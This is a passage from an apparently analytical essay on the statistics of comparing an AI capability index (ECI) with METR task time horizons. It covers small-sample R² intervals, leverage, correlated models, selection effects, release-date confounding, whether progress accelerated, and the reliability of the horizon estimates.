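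The predictors were also tested on different sets of AI models, which can change R² a great deal. For the six models whose TH1.0 horizons were compared with the formula earlier (GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5), a new least-squares line through their capability scores and log horizons has an R² of 0.94. Leaving out the two Claude models raises it above 0.99, so whether the same predictor has a higher R² than FrontierMath's 0.97 depends on which models are included. Ho and colleagues do not report the capability score's R² on FrontierMath's ten models, so we cannot determine from their figures which of the two is the better predictor.

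### How wide is the uncertainty?

Even with a single predictor, another ten models would have given another R². The usual way to estimate how different it might be is Fisher's transformation, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher. It works on the correlation r, which for a fitted straight line is the square root of R². Near 1, the sampling errors of r are lopsided, because r can fall a long way but can hardly rise. The transformation stretches the scale so that the errors become roughly normal:

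z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On this scale the standard error is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, whatever the value of r.

For FrontierMath, r is √0.97, or 0.985, and z is 2.44. With ten models the standard error is 1/√7, or 0.378, so the 95% interval for z is 2.44 ± 1.96 × 0.378, or 1.70 to 3.18. The inverse formula, r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1), converts these limits to correlations of 0.935 and 0.997. Squaring them gives an interval for R² of 0.87 to 0.99.

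The same steps give the other intervals in this table:

| Result | Shared models | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, R² = 0.97 | 10 | 0.87 to 0.99 |
| Capability score, R² = 0.85 | 25 | 0.69 to 0.93 |
| Capability score, R² = 0.85 | 10 | 0.49 to 0.96 |
| Any two measures, r = 0.7 | 5 | −0.48 to 0.98 |

The first two intervals overlap between 0.87 and 0.93. To test the difference, divide the gap in z, 0.84, by its standard error, √(1/7 + 1/22) or 0.43. This gives 1.93, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96, so by this test FrontierMath's lead is not obviously noise. However, the test assumes two separate samples of models and doesn't account for FrontierMath being the standout among 18 benchmarks.

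The last row of the table, for five shared models, is the most discouraging. Ho and colleagues required at least five, as does Epoch AI in its study of correlations between benchmarks, though Epoch AI warns that its estimates rest on few observations, which are subject to selection biases. With five models, a correlation of 0.7 is compatible with relationships ranging from moderately negative to almost perfectly positive. Rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, has the same problem. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, and 14 of those orders have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with any given ranking, so two unrelated benchmarks would agree this well 12% of the time.

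AI models poorly satisfy the assumptions of Fisher's method. According to *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*, the method assumes that the pairs of values are independent, come from the same distribution, and follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. Models from one developer are not independent, and a sample with one old model far below a cluster of recent ones does not look bivariate normal.

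Small samples also make z slightly too large on average, by roughly r/(2(n − 1)). *Underestimation of Pearson's product moment correlation statistic* uses Harold Hotelling's more elaborate correction, which has an extra term for ten or fewer observations. For FrontierMath the simple formula gives a bias of about 0.05, which is small next to a margin of 0.74 on either side.

### Why held-out R² needs different treatment

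Fisher's intervals apply to a squared correlation, which measures how closely points follow the straight line that fits them best, and not to held-out R², which measures how well a line fitted earlier predicts new points. If every predicted horizon is four times the measured one, the logs of the two still have a correlation of 1, but the held-out R² can be well below zero.

Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, point out that the standard errors and confidence intervals derived for ordinary R² no longer hold when R² is computed on held-out data. They define this held-out R² by comparing the fitted line's predictions with a baseline that ignores the index and predicts the mean of the data used for fitting.

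R² can change greatly with the choice of baseline. In the earlier invented example, the line's predictions for two new models were each one doubling too low, and R² was −3 when measured against the new models' own mean. The mean of the data used to fit the line was 6 doublings, or 64 minutes, which is 2 and 3 doublings below the new horizons of 256 and 512 minutes. Measured against that mean, the same predictions give an R² of 1 − 2/13, or 0.85. Ho and colleagues do not specify which baseline they used, so the negative R² values for SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench are hard to interpret.

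Hawinkel and colleagues also provide a standard error for held-out R². It combines the uncertainties in the squared errors of the line and the baseline. These errors tend to rise and fall together because both come from the same observed outcomes, so the method estimates their correlation by leaving out or resampling observations. The simulations with a single predictor start at 20 observations, twice the size of a ten-model validation set. For ten models, the Fisher interval from 0.49 to 0.96 is only a rough indication, and the true uncertainty may well be larger.

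### Picking a winner from small validation sets

If someone tests many predictors and reports the best, part of its lead will be luck. Suppose all 18 benchmarks were equally good, with a true R² of 0.62, the median Ho and colleagues found. With ten models per benchmark, the highest of the 18 R² values would average about 0.9, and one or two would exceed 0.85.

The validation sets may have been smaller than that. If Ho and colleagues split FrontierMath's ten models in the same 60/40 proportion as the full sample, the 0.97 comes from only about four models. With four models per benchmark, if all 18 benchmarks were equally good, about six would beat 0.85 by chance, and six did. The exact match is a coincidence, since the calculation treats held-out R² as a squared correlation and the benchmarks as independent. Still, six scores above 0.85 are weak evidence that any single benchmark is better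 than the index.

The median of 0.62 is a fairer comparison than the maximum because it wasn't selected for being high. Similarly, *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera et al., 2024) recommends judging a correlation between two benchmarks against the correlations that other benchmarks have with the same reference, instead of a fixed threshold such as 0.7 or 0.8. The capability score does well by this standard, though its correlation comes from a different set of models, which could have raised or lowered it.

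Ho and colleagues' R² of 0.85 probably comes from a validation set of about ten models. There are more than five million ways to choose ten models from the 26 shared ones, and they report the result for one random choice. A single unusual model can change the result substantially. For example, if all ten predictions were off by a factor of 1.5 and the R² was 0.85, increasing one of those errors to a factor of four would lower the R² to 0.69, assuming the same total variation.

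Perlitz and colleagues measured this kind of instability on real benchmarks by repeatedly drawing random subsets of models and recalculating the rank correlation. With small subsets, the standard deviation of the correlation approached 0.25. The correlation between Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, and MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models they compared. They recommend comparing at least ten models, chosen at random from the full range of ability.

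*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) follows this advice with 15 models and reports that a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. That is precise enough to distinguish strong agreement from none. That doesn't mean 10 or 15 models are enough to distinguish a very good predictor from a good one, as the comparison between FrontierMath and the index requires.

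### How one old model can set the slope

In a least-squares fit, models far from the average have the most influence on the slope. Statisticians measure this with leverage:

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / S

The symbols mean the same as in the confidence band formula. Leverage measures how much a model's own measurement affects the fitted line at that model's position. It lies between 0 and 1, and its average for a straight line is 2/n.

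In the six-model example above, GPT-4 has a leverage of 0.84, compared with an average of 0.33. If METR had measured GPT-4's horizon as twice as long, the fitted line would have been 0.84 doublings higher at GPT-4's position. The line therefore has to pass close to GPT-4 almost regardless of where the other five points lie, so GPT-4's small residual is weak evidence that the line fits well.

Removing GPT-4 cuts the slope from 3.1 to 1.6, so that a doubling of the horizon takes about 10 ECI points instead of about 5. The line through the five newer models predicts a horizon of 24 minutes for GPT-4, but METR measured 5.4 minutes. The shallower slope is not necessarily more accurate, because the five newer models cover a narrow range of capability and are consistent with any slope between about 0.2 and 3.1. Most of the information about the slope comes from GPT-4, so any error in its score or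 horizon would affect conclusions drawn from the fit.

R² can be very misleading with these same six models. The published formula of Ho and colleagues, without refitting, has an R² of 0.88 on all six but −0.68 on the five newer models alone, measured against those five models' mean. The predictions don't change, but GPT-4's very short horizon no longer adds to the total variation.

A single model would normally have less influence on a fit to 26 models than GPT-4 has on a fit to six. But if a sample consists mostly of recent models, the few old ones can still strongly influence the fit, as GPT-4 does among the six.

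### Models that are not independent

Developers reuse training data, methods and sometimes whole models, so two related models provide less information than two unrelated ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

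Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more often on their errors when they shared a developer or base architecture. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture by 7.6. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. This complicates comparisons with time horizons, because METR mostly tests the strongest models.

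Choosing the same wrong answer is different from missing the regression line in the same direction, so these figures cannot be applied directly here. But both Claude models in the six-model example lie above the published line, which hints that their deviations from it are related. If Anthropic's training generally favours long software tasks, the second Claude model adds little information beyond the first.

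Survey statisticians have a rough formula for the loss of information. If a sample consists of groups of m members and the correlation within each group is ρ, its effective size is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If 25 models came from five developers, with five models each, and the errors of models from the same developer had a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size would be 25/3, or about 8. For an R² of 0.85, Fisher's formula would then give an interval of about 0.41–0.97, instead of 0.69–0.93. The correlation of 0.5 is invented, and the formula for effective sample size was designed for averages, but the example shows roughly how much a count of 25 could overstate the evidence.

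Geneticists face a similar problem with related animals and people. *Confidence intervals for validation statistics with data truncation in genomic prediction* uses Fisher's interval but states that its assumption of independence fails in genetic evaluations. *A parametric bootstrap approach for computing confidence intervals for genetic correlations* describes a version that replaces n with an effective sample size calculated from a kinship matrix, a table of how closely each pair of individuals is related. AI models have no equivalent table, because developers often do not disclose which models they used to train others. One could estimate relatedness from shared errors, but in Kim and colleagues' data, two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

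### Who chooses the models?

Epoch AI takes time horizons directly from METR, so a comparison can include only the models METR chose to test. If METR tested every model above a certain ECI, for example, the fitted line could still be right for models in that range. The line is more likely to be wrong if METR's choice depends on whether a model is likely to do better or worse on long tasks than its ECI would predict.

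Suppose a large group of models has the same ECI and a typical horizon of 60 minutes, with individual horizons differing from this by a factor of about 1.5. If evaluators test only the half with the longest horizons, perhaps because developers promote those models as coding agents, the typical horizon of the tested models will be about 83 minutes. A line fitted to them will then be about 38% too high for the whole group. The scatter among the tested models will also shrink, to a factor of about 1.3, so the fit will look better than one using all the models, even though it describes the group less accurately.

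Nobody knows whether METR's choices have this effect, or how large it is. Because METR is interested in frontier models, it could instead favour systems with impressive benchmark results, including some whose scores overstate their ability. The index values of those overrated systems would be too high for their horizons, so the fitted line would predict horizons that are too short for ordinary models.

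The overlap for a single benchmark includes only models that someone has also run on that benchmark. FrontierMath is recent and very difficult, so older models are less likely to have results on it. A score of exactly 0% also has no finite logit, so any model with that score would have to be left out or adjusted. Whether a model is in the sample can therefore depend on its ability, and the samples for different benchmarks may differ in more than size.

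### One name, several versions

Before fitting, a researcher has to match each model's index value to its horizon, and product names are unreliable for this. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024. Ho and colleagues give them capability scores of 1.81 and 1.97, for which their formula predicts horizons of 8 and 15 minutes. Pairing METR's horizon for one version with the other's score would add an error of a factor of 1.8, larger than the formula's typical error of 1.5.

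Reasoning settings create a similar problem within a single model version, because many recent models can use more or less computation on a question. The index uses each model's best result on a benchmark, but METR may have tested the model at a lower setting. If different settings gave the best results on different benchmarks, the index value combines several settings, and no single configuration that METR could run would correspond to it exactly.

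If this raised every model's score by the same amount, only the height of the line would change. But older models usually have no such settings, so the slope can change too. Suppose an old model scores 1.60 on capability and a new one would score 2.60 at the setting METR used. At the slope of 3.69 found by Ho and colleagues, this one-unit gap multiplies the horizon by 40. If the new model's best results raise its score to 2.70, the same two horizons are 1.1 units apart and the slope falls to 3.35. One unit then multiplies the horizon by 29.

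Random mismatches add noise and tend to lower R², but a mismatch that grows with capability can change the slope while leaving the points close to the line. A high R² therefore does not prove that the matching was correct. Ho and colleagues list better infrastructure for like-for-like comparisons of benchmark scores as future work.

### What the remedies can repair

The simplest improvement is to compare predictors on the same models. For FrontierMath, this would involve predicting time horizons separately from the FrontierMath score and the capability score, using the ten or so models that have all three measures, and comparing the errors model by model. Ho and colleagues have published their code, so this should not be difficult.

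A paired comparison tests both predictors on the same models, so neither benefits from an easier set, but ten models are still very few. If the two predictors were equally good, each would come closer for about half of the models. One would have to come closer for at least nine of the ten for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. By chance, one or the other would come closer for eight or more about 11% of the time. FrontierMath was one of the 38 benchmarks used to compute the capability score, which makes the two predictors more alike and a clear winner less likely.

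Leave-one-out testing makes better use of a small sample than a single 60/40 split. It removes one model, fits the line to the rest, predicts the missing horizon, and repeats this for every model. In the six-model example, the ordinary R² is 0.94, but the leave-one-out R², as Hawinkel and colleagues define it, is 0.72. GPT-4 accounts for more than three quarters of the squared error, so the test also shows its leverage. For larger samples, Hawinkel and colleagues recommend cross-validation, which leaves out groups of models in turn, and they note that repeating it with different random groups makes the estimate less variable. The result would then no longer depend on one split out of five million.

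Leaving out one model at a time understates the prediction error when a close relative remains in the data. With only Claude Opus 4 removed from the six models, its measured horizon is 1.8 times the prediction, and with only Claude 3.7 Sonnet removed, the factor is 1.3. Removing both raises the factors to 2.0 and 1.4, because neither model can then pull the line towards the other. This leave-one-developer-out test, which removes all of a developer's models at once, better indicates how well the line will predict horizons for a company whose models METR has never tested. But it cannot detect similarities between different companies' models, and with only a few developers in the data, its result is very uncertain.

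Another option is to split the models by date. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), which estimates models' benchmark scores from a small number of questions, tested its methods on 395 models, using first a random quarter of them as the test set and then the most recent quarter. The date split is more relevant for predicting the horizons of future models. With METR's data, it would leave a test set of only six or seven models, probably with similar horizons, so even a useful line could have a negative R².

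The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without assuming a normal distribution. It draws models at random from the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new sample of the original size, and then refits the line. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the slopes or R² values serves as an interval. In the six-model example, GPT-4 would be absent from (5/6)⁶, or 33%, of these samples, and their slopes would depend only on the 2025 models. The slopes would vary widely across all the samples, reflecting real uncertainty in the fit.

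With very few models, though, the bootstrap can give meaningless results. When it resamples five models, about 10% of the new samples contain only two different ones. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so these samples have an R² of 1 whatever the real relationship. Resampling whole developers instead of single models accounts for some of the dependence between related models, but leaves even fewer units to draw from. Resampling cannot correct for the models that METR did not test, because they never appear in a new sample.

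A researcher with many models can also reduce the dependence among them before the analysis. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) selected 114 models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more. The highest remaining correlation was 0.78, so even these models were far from independent. Dropping models this way would probably leave too few in a sample of 26.

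Randomly selecting models from a wide pool is more powerful where it is possible. Perlitz and colleagues found that using more models and sampling them randomly cut the standard deviation of their agreement scores from 0.31 to 0.20. The standard deviation fell to 0.10 when they also combined several reference benchmarks into one and judged each correlation relative to others. METR's evaluations are slow and expensive, so researchers comparing an index with time horizons cannot simply sample more models.

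Researchers can at least report n with every R². For held-out results, this means reporting how many models were used to fit the line, how many were used to test it, and what baseline was used to calculate R². A list of the models, with exact versions and reasoning settings, is more useful because other people can then repeat the fit without GPT-4, or without Anthropic's models, and see how the result changes.

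## Do the measures agree only because both rise over time?

Newer AI models do better than older ones on almost everything, so almost any two measures of AI ability will correlate over a long enough period. In the same way, shoe size correlates with reading ability among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. Release date, like age, could be a confounder that makes two measures look related even if they have nothing else in common. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about correlations between benchmarks over long date ranges. The R² of 0.85 between the capability score and the time horizon might therefore reflect little more than the rise in both between 2023 and 2025.

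### How much correlation a shared trend can produce

Suppose two measures, X and Y, each consist of the same time trend T plus a residual of their own:

X = T + E₁ and Y = T + E₂

Suppose two measures, X and Y, are each the sum of the same time trend and a separate residual. The trend has a variance of 9, each residual has a variance of 1, and the residuals are unrelated to each other and to the trend. The correlation between X and Y is the shared variance divided by the total, 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, which gives an R² of 0.81. All of that correlation comes from the trend, so knowing that a model does unusually well on X for its release date doesn't help predict whether it will do unusually well on Y.

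If the models come from a much shorter period, so that the variance of the trend falls to 1, the correlation drops to 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, and R² to 0.25, although the measures haven't changed.

This drop is an example of range restriction, and it would happen even if T were real ability instead of date. Two excellent tests of running speed will correlate strongly across the whole population but much less among Olympic finalists, who differ so little that measurement noise makes up more of the variation. A low correlation in a narrow sample is therefore weak evidence that two measures disagree. Two measures can also correlate highly in a wide sample just because they share a trend, so a high correlation there is weak evidence that they agree about anything else.

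The overall correlation is also bad at telling these situations apart. The table adds a component of ability that both measures pick up and that has nothing to do with release date:

| Variance of trend | Variance of shared ability | Variance of each residual | Correlation | Correlation with date held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
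| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The correlations in the first two rows are 0.90 and 0.91, a difference too small to detect in any realistic sample of AI models. Only the last column shows that the measures in the first row share just a trend over time, whereas in the second row, models that are good for their age on one measure also tend to be good for their age on the other.

### Three ways to remove the trend

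The most direct method is partial correlation. It fits a straight line to each measure against release date and then correlates the residuals, so it asks whether models that are ahead of their time on one measure are also ahead on the other. With r for the ordinary correlations and t for release date, the formula is:

r(XY given t) = (r_XY − r_Xt × r_Yt) / √((1 − r_Xt²)(1 − r_Yt²))

In the invented example with no shared ability, X and Y each have a correlation of 0.949 with the trend. Their product is 0.9, so the numerator is zero and the agreement disappears. However, the method removes only a straight-line trend. If both measures bend upwards in the same year, some of the bend will remain in both sets of residuals and look like agreement.

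A second approach compares changes instead of levels. It tests whether the horizon lengthens by an unusually large factor when the ECI rises by an unusually large amount from one version of a model to the next. If versions are evenly spaced in time, a steady trend adds the same amount to every change, so it cannot create a correlation between changes in the two measures. Comparing versions from the same developer also cancels out any constant tendency of, for example, Claude models to do better on METR's tasks than their ECI suggests. However, changes are noisier than levels, because the difference between two noisy measurements has twice the noise variance of either one. If the spacing is uneven, the trend can still create a correlation, since a longer gap between versions tends to bring a larger gain on both measures.

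The simplest option is to compare only models released within a few months of each other, so that the trend over time has little effect. This requires no assumption about the trend's shape, but it leaves few models, and their narrow range of ability will lower the correlation even if the measures agree well.

### What the public values show

Ho and colleagues do not report any of these tests for capability scores and time horizons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compares the two trends, but not the models' departures from them. However, it includes tables of ECI values and METR's TH1.0 horizons, both with release dates, which is enough for a rough calculation.

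Twenty-six models appear in both tables under matching names and versions, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The correlation between ECI and the logarithm of the horizon is 0.94. Release date has a correlation of 0.87 with ECI and 0.82 with the log horizon, so date alone accounts for about three quarters of the variation in ECI and two thirds of the variation in the log horizon. The shared rise over time could therefore explain some of the agreement between the measures.

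| Test | Sample | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 26 models | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Release date held fixed | 26 models | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Release date held fixed, without GPT-4 | 25 models | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Steps between versions | 13 steps | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Steps between versions, without the largest | 12 steps | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Released April to September 2025 | 11 models | 0.63 | 0.40 |

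If the two measures shared only a straight-line trend, the partial correlation would be close to zero, but it is 0.82. Some models released within days of each other differ on both measures, and release date cannot explain these gaps. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview (ECI 135, horizon 22 minutes) a week before Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B (ECI 129, horizon 5 minutes). In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b (ECI 140, horizon 42 minutes) and GPT-5 (ECI 150, horizon 137 minutes) two days apart.

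GPT-4 is the only model in the sample from before 2024, and it contributes more than a third of the variation in release dates. Leaving it out lowers the partial correlation to 0.76, so the result doesn't depend on that one model.

The steps in the table run between successive versions in the Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4, OpenAI o-series, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen lines. By far the largest step, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, covers fifteen months, 16.5 ECI points and 3.7 doublings of the horizon. Including it raises the correlation from 0.70 to 0.93, much as a wide date range raises the correlation between levels, so 0.70 is the fairer figure. Neighbouring steps also share a model (Claude Sonnet 4 ends one step and begins the next), so the twelve steps carry less information than twelve independent observations would.

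The last row is the hardest to interpret. Release date has almost no relation to ECI within these six months (a correlation of 0.14), so a shared trend cannot be producing the agreement. But the correlation between the measures has fallen to 0.63, and with eleven models its 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.89.

Range restriction would produce most of this fall. The standard deviation of ECI is 8.0 points in the full sample and 3.0 among the eleven. If the slope and scatter of the full sample also applied within the window, the narrower spread alone would reduce the correlation from 0.94 to about 0.73. The typical error around the fitted line is the same in both samples, a factor of 1.5 in task length. ECI therefore predicts the horizon about as accurately in the narrow sample as in the wide one, but the narrow sample has fewer large differences to explain.

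An error of that size still matters when the models are close together. Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 have ECIs of 146.2, 146.4 and 146.8, and METR measured their horizons at 39, 122 and 91 minutes. Excluding Gemini 2.5 Pro leaves ten models with a correlation of 0.80. Excluding instead the two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, leaves nine with a correlation of 0.34. Much of the agreement within the window therefore comes from the contrast between leading commercial systems and weaker open ones. It is much less clear whether the ECI can rank the leading systems of a single season by time horizon.

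These figures are rough for other reasons too. If this edition of the ECI already used METR's horizons as an input, all the correlations are somewhat too high. Some reasoning settings also differ. For example, the ECI table lists o3 at high effort, but METR tested it at medium. Still, these results make it unlikely that the measures agree only because both rise over time.

### Did both measures speed up in 2024?

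Any two growing quantities rise together, but few change pace at the same time. If the ECI and the time horizon did, that would be more specific evidence that they track the same thing. It would still be only one event, however many models were released before and after it.

Epoch AI looked for such a bend in the ECI using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Seventeen of them set a new record when they appeared. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to these record values, tried 5,000 possible dates for the join, and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 ECI points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of 85%, which Epoch AI reports as 90% in its summary.

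A bent line will always fit at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI also compared them using the AIC and BIC, two scores that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. Both scores were better for the bent line, and the difference in AIC corresponds to an evidence ratio of 13.5 to 1. When Epoch AI resampled the record values 2,000 times, the bent line had the better AIC in 90% of the samples and the better BIC in about 80%.

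Epoch AI currently estimates that growth in METR's horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024. If the logarithm of the horizon were an exact straight-line function of ECI, both measures would have to accelerate on the same day and by the same proportion. The estimates don't match. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the size of the ECI acceleration, 1.3 to 3.1 times, includes METR's 1.4, but its interval for the date, March 2023 to 19 August 2024, excludes October 2024. METR's date is also uncertain, so the six-month difference is not a contradiction, but the two accelerations are only roughly the same.

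Estimates of how much METR's task-length trend accelerated also vary. Ho and colleagues use a figure from Kwa and colleagues, who suggested that the doubling time might have fallen from seven months to four in 2024. That would be a speed-up of 1.75 times, close to the 1.95 times that Ho and colleagues found in their own capability scores, where the break again falls in April 2024. A speed-up of 1.4 times would match less closely.

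### How often the method raises a false alarm

Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on synthetic data, where they knew whether and when progress sped up. They simulated models whose capability rose linearly over time, with random noise, and in some runs made it rise faster from a chosen date. Benchmark difficulty rose steadily throughout. They scored each simulated model on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The method then estimated capabilities from the scores, fit two lines to the frontier, and flagged an acceleration if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

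With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up. But in simulations with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. A few records that are high or low by chance can change the slope of a fitted line, and a method that chooses its own breakpoint tends to choose the point where they change it most.

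Because the method's false-alarm rate is 38%, an alarm could raise the odds of a real acceleration by a factor of at most 1/0.38, or 2.6, even if the method never missed one. Someone who began with even odds would end at about 72% at most. The method did not quite raise an alarm on the historical data, because the value of 1.95 was just under the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set. They recommend using the method with other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further study.

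METR's horizons don't provide that other evidence independently, because many of the same models set the records on both measures. If one developer happens to release an outstanding model early, the slopes of both trend lines will change. If each measure had a 38% chance of a false alarm, this overlap would make a false alarm on both more likely than the 14% expected if they were independent.

### Epoch AI's comparison of four measures

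A better test is whether a curve that allows for acceleration predicts the performance of new models more accurately than a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's TH1.1 horizon, an index built from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

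Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. A third allowed a single bend if the BIC favoured it. The other five curve upwards, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic correction, through quadratic, power-law and exponential curves, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

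Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to an early stretch of data, measured the curve's errors on later models, then added one more observation to the fit and repeated the process. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. To check robustness, it prepared the data in four ways, such as including only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

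On the ECI, the METR horizon and the mathematics index, accelerating curves fit the data clearly better than the single straight line. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, fit best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. This fits Epoch AI's later ECI data, in which non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year, while the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. But several of the upward curves also fit well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate.

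WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting developers have not focused on in training. It also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily miss an acceleration.

Three out of four is weaker support than it sounds, because the three measures overlap. The ECI and the mathematics index share FrontierMath and other benchmarks. Epoch AI adds that all three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Developers can therefore train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check.

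The results also point to a second possible confounder. If reasoning models jumped ahead on both measures at once, the jump would create a correlation that adjusting for release date doesn't fully remove. However, the eleven models from April to September 2025 can all reason before answering, so the correlation of 0.63 among them cannot come from the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. With so small a sample, this is only weak evidence against this explanation.

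### Could a measurement artefact bend both lines?

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that the two accelerations may both come from how people build tests. Suppose, for example, that models gain one unit of knowledge and two units of reasoning ability every year. Early benchmarks mostly test knowledge, and later ones mostly test reasoning. An index built from all of them will rise by about one unit a year at first and about two units a year later, so it will show an acceleration even though both abilities improved at a constant rate.

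Lewis thinks something like this could have happened to the ECI. Most of the many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. He reran the published code and found that the slopes of benchmarks released since 2024 were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. Without the fit's penalty on large values, the ratio was about 2.

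METR's suite is the same for every model, so the artefact would have to arise differently there. Lewis points out that the suite joins two sets of tasks. The easiest quarter or so are single software actions that take people seconds, and most of the rest are longer tasks that require many such actions in a row. Small improvements in accuracy on each action matter more on the longer tasks. A model that gets each action right 90% of the time will complete a chain of ten 35% of the time, and at 95%, it will do so 60% of the time. Steady improvement could therefore look like acceleration as models move from the short tasks to the long ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, has no such join and showed no acceleration.

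METR's comments give this some support. METR acknowledges that it drew its tasks from a loosely defined population and that other reasonable choices could produce quite different trends.

Lewis's argument is a bigger problem for the claim that progress sped up than for the correlation. That claim requires a point on the scale to represent the same amount of capability everywhere, but a correlation can stay high even if parts of the scale are stretched considerably. Lewis finds that the ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, which contains no information about the size of the gaps between them.

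He also calls his evidence far from conclusive. The slopes would be steeper if the artefact were real, but they would also be steeper if newer benchmarks separated similar models more sharply and the equation corrected for this properly, as it is meant to. Most of the results may also come from recent models with an ECI near 150. Benchmarks that are much too easy or too hard for those models would then have shallow slopes only because the scores bunch at one end.

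The best reply is that the top models seem to have passed the join between short and long tasks too early for it to explain the acceleration. If the join lies about a quarter of the way up the suite, the acceleration should come when the best models pass that point. But in Epoch AI's table of METR results, GPT-4 already averaged 0.36 in March 2023. The frontier reached 0.53 in October 2024, the month of the estimated bend, and 0.75 in November 2025. It gained 17 percentage points in the nineteen months before the bend and 22 in the thirteen months after it, all well above the join. This reasoning holds only if these averages are comparable with the scores Lewis used. Even then it isn't decisive, because a model that averages 0.36 may still fail some of the short tasks, which would spread the effect over a longer period.

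A change in late 2024 could also have a simpler explanation. Developers began to train models to reason at length, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the models became better at such problems. This would produce a real acceleration on both measures and none on WeirdML, without any flaw in the scales. This explanation is hard to tell apart from Lewis's because both predict faster progress on reasoning tests and slower progress elsewhere. They differ on whether reasoning ability began to improve faster in 2024 or had been improving at the same pace all along without the benchmarks of the time capturing the improvement.

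Refitting the ECI with only the benchmarks that existed before 2024 would help decide between them, because the newer benchmarks could not have caused a bend that remained. Lewis did not try this because he thought losing so much data might also hide a real bend. Not finding the bend would therefore prove little, but finding it would be evidence against his explanation.

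## Is the time horizon reliable enough to test the index against?

METR's horizons are estimates too, and in a regression their errors make the index look like a worse fit. They are precise enough to separate a model that manages ten-minute tasks from one that manages five-hour tasks, but not to rank two strong models released in the same season. Above about 16 hours, they carry very little information. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, writes in a METR note that the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

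### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

TH1.1 contains 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR has measured human times for only five of these 31 and relies on estimates for the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, reports that 29% of tasks in the whole suite have expert estimates instead of measured times.

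With so few long tasks, a strong model's result depends on which ones are in the suite. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes on TH1.1, and was 110 to 1,268 minutes on the older TH1.0. The TH1.1 interval spans 2.1 doublings. At 4.5 ECI points per doubling, that range is more than 9 points, nearly half the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

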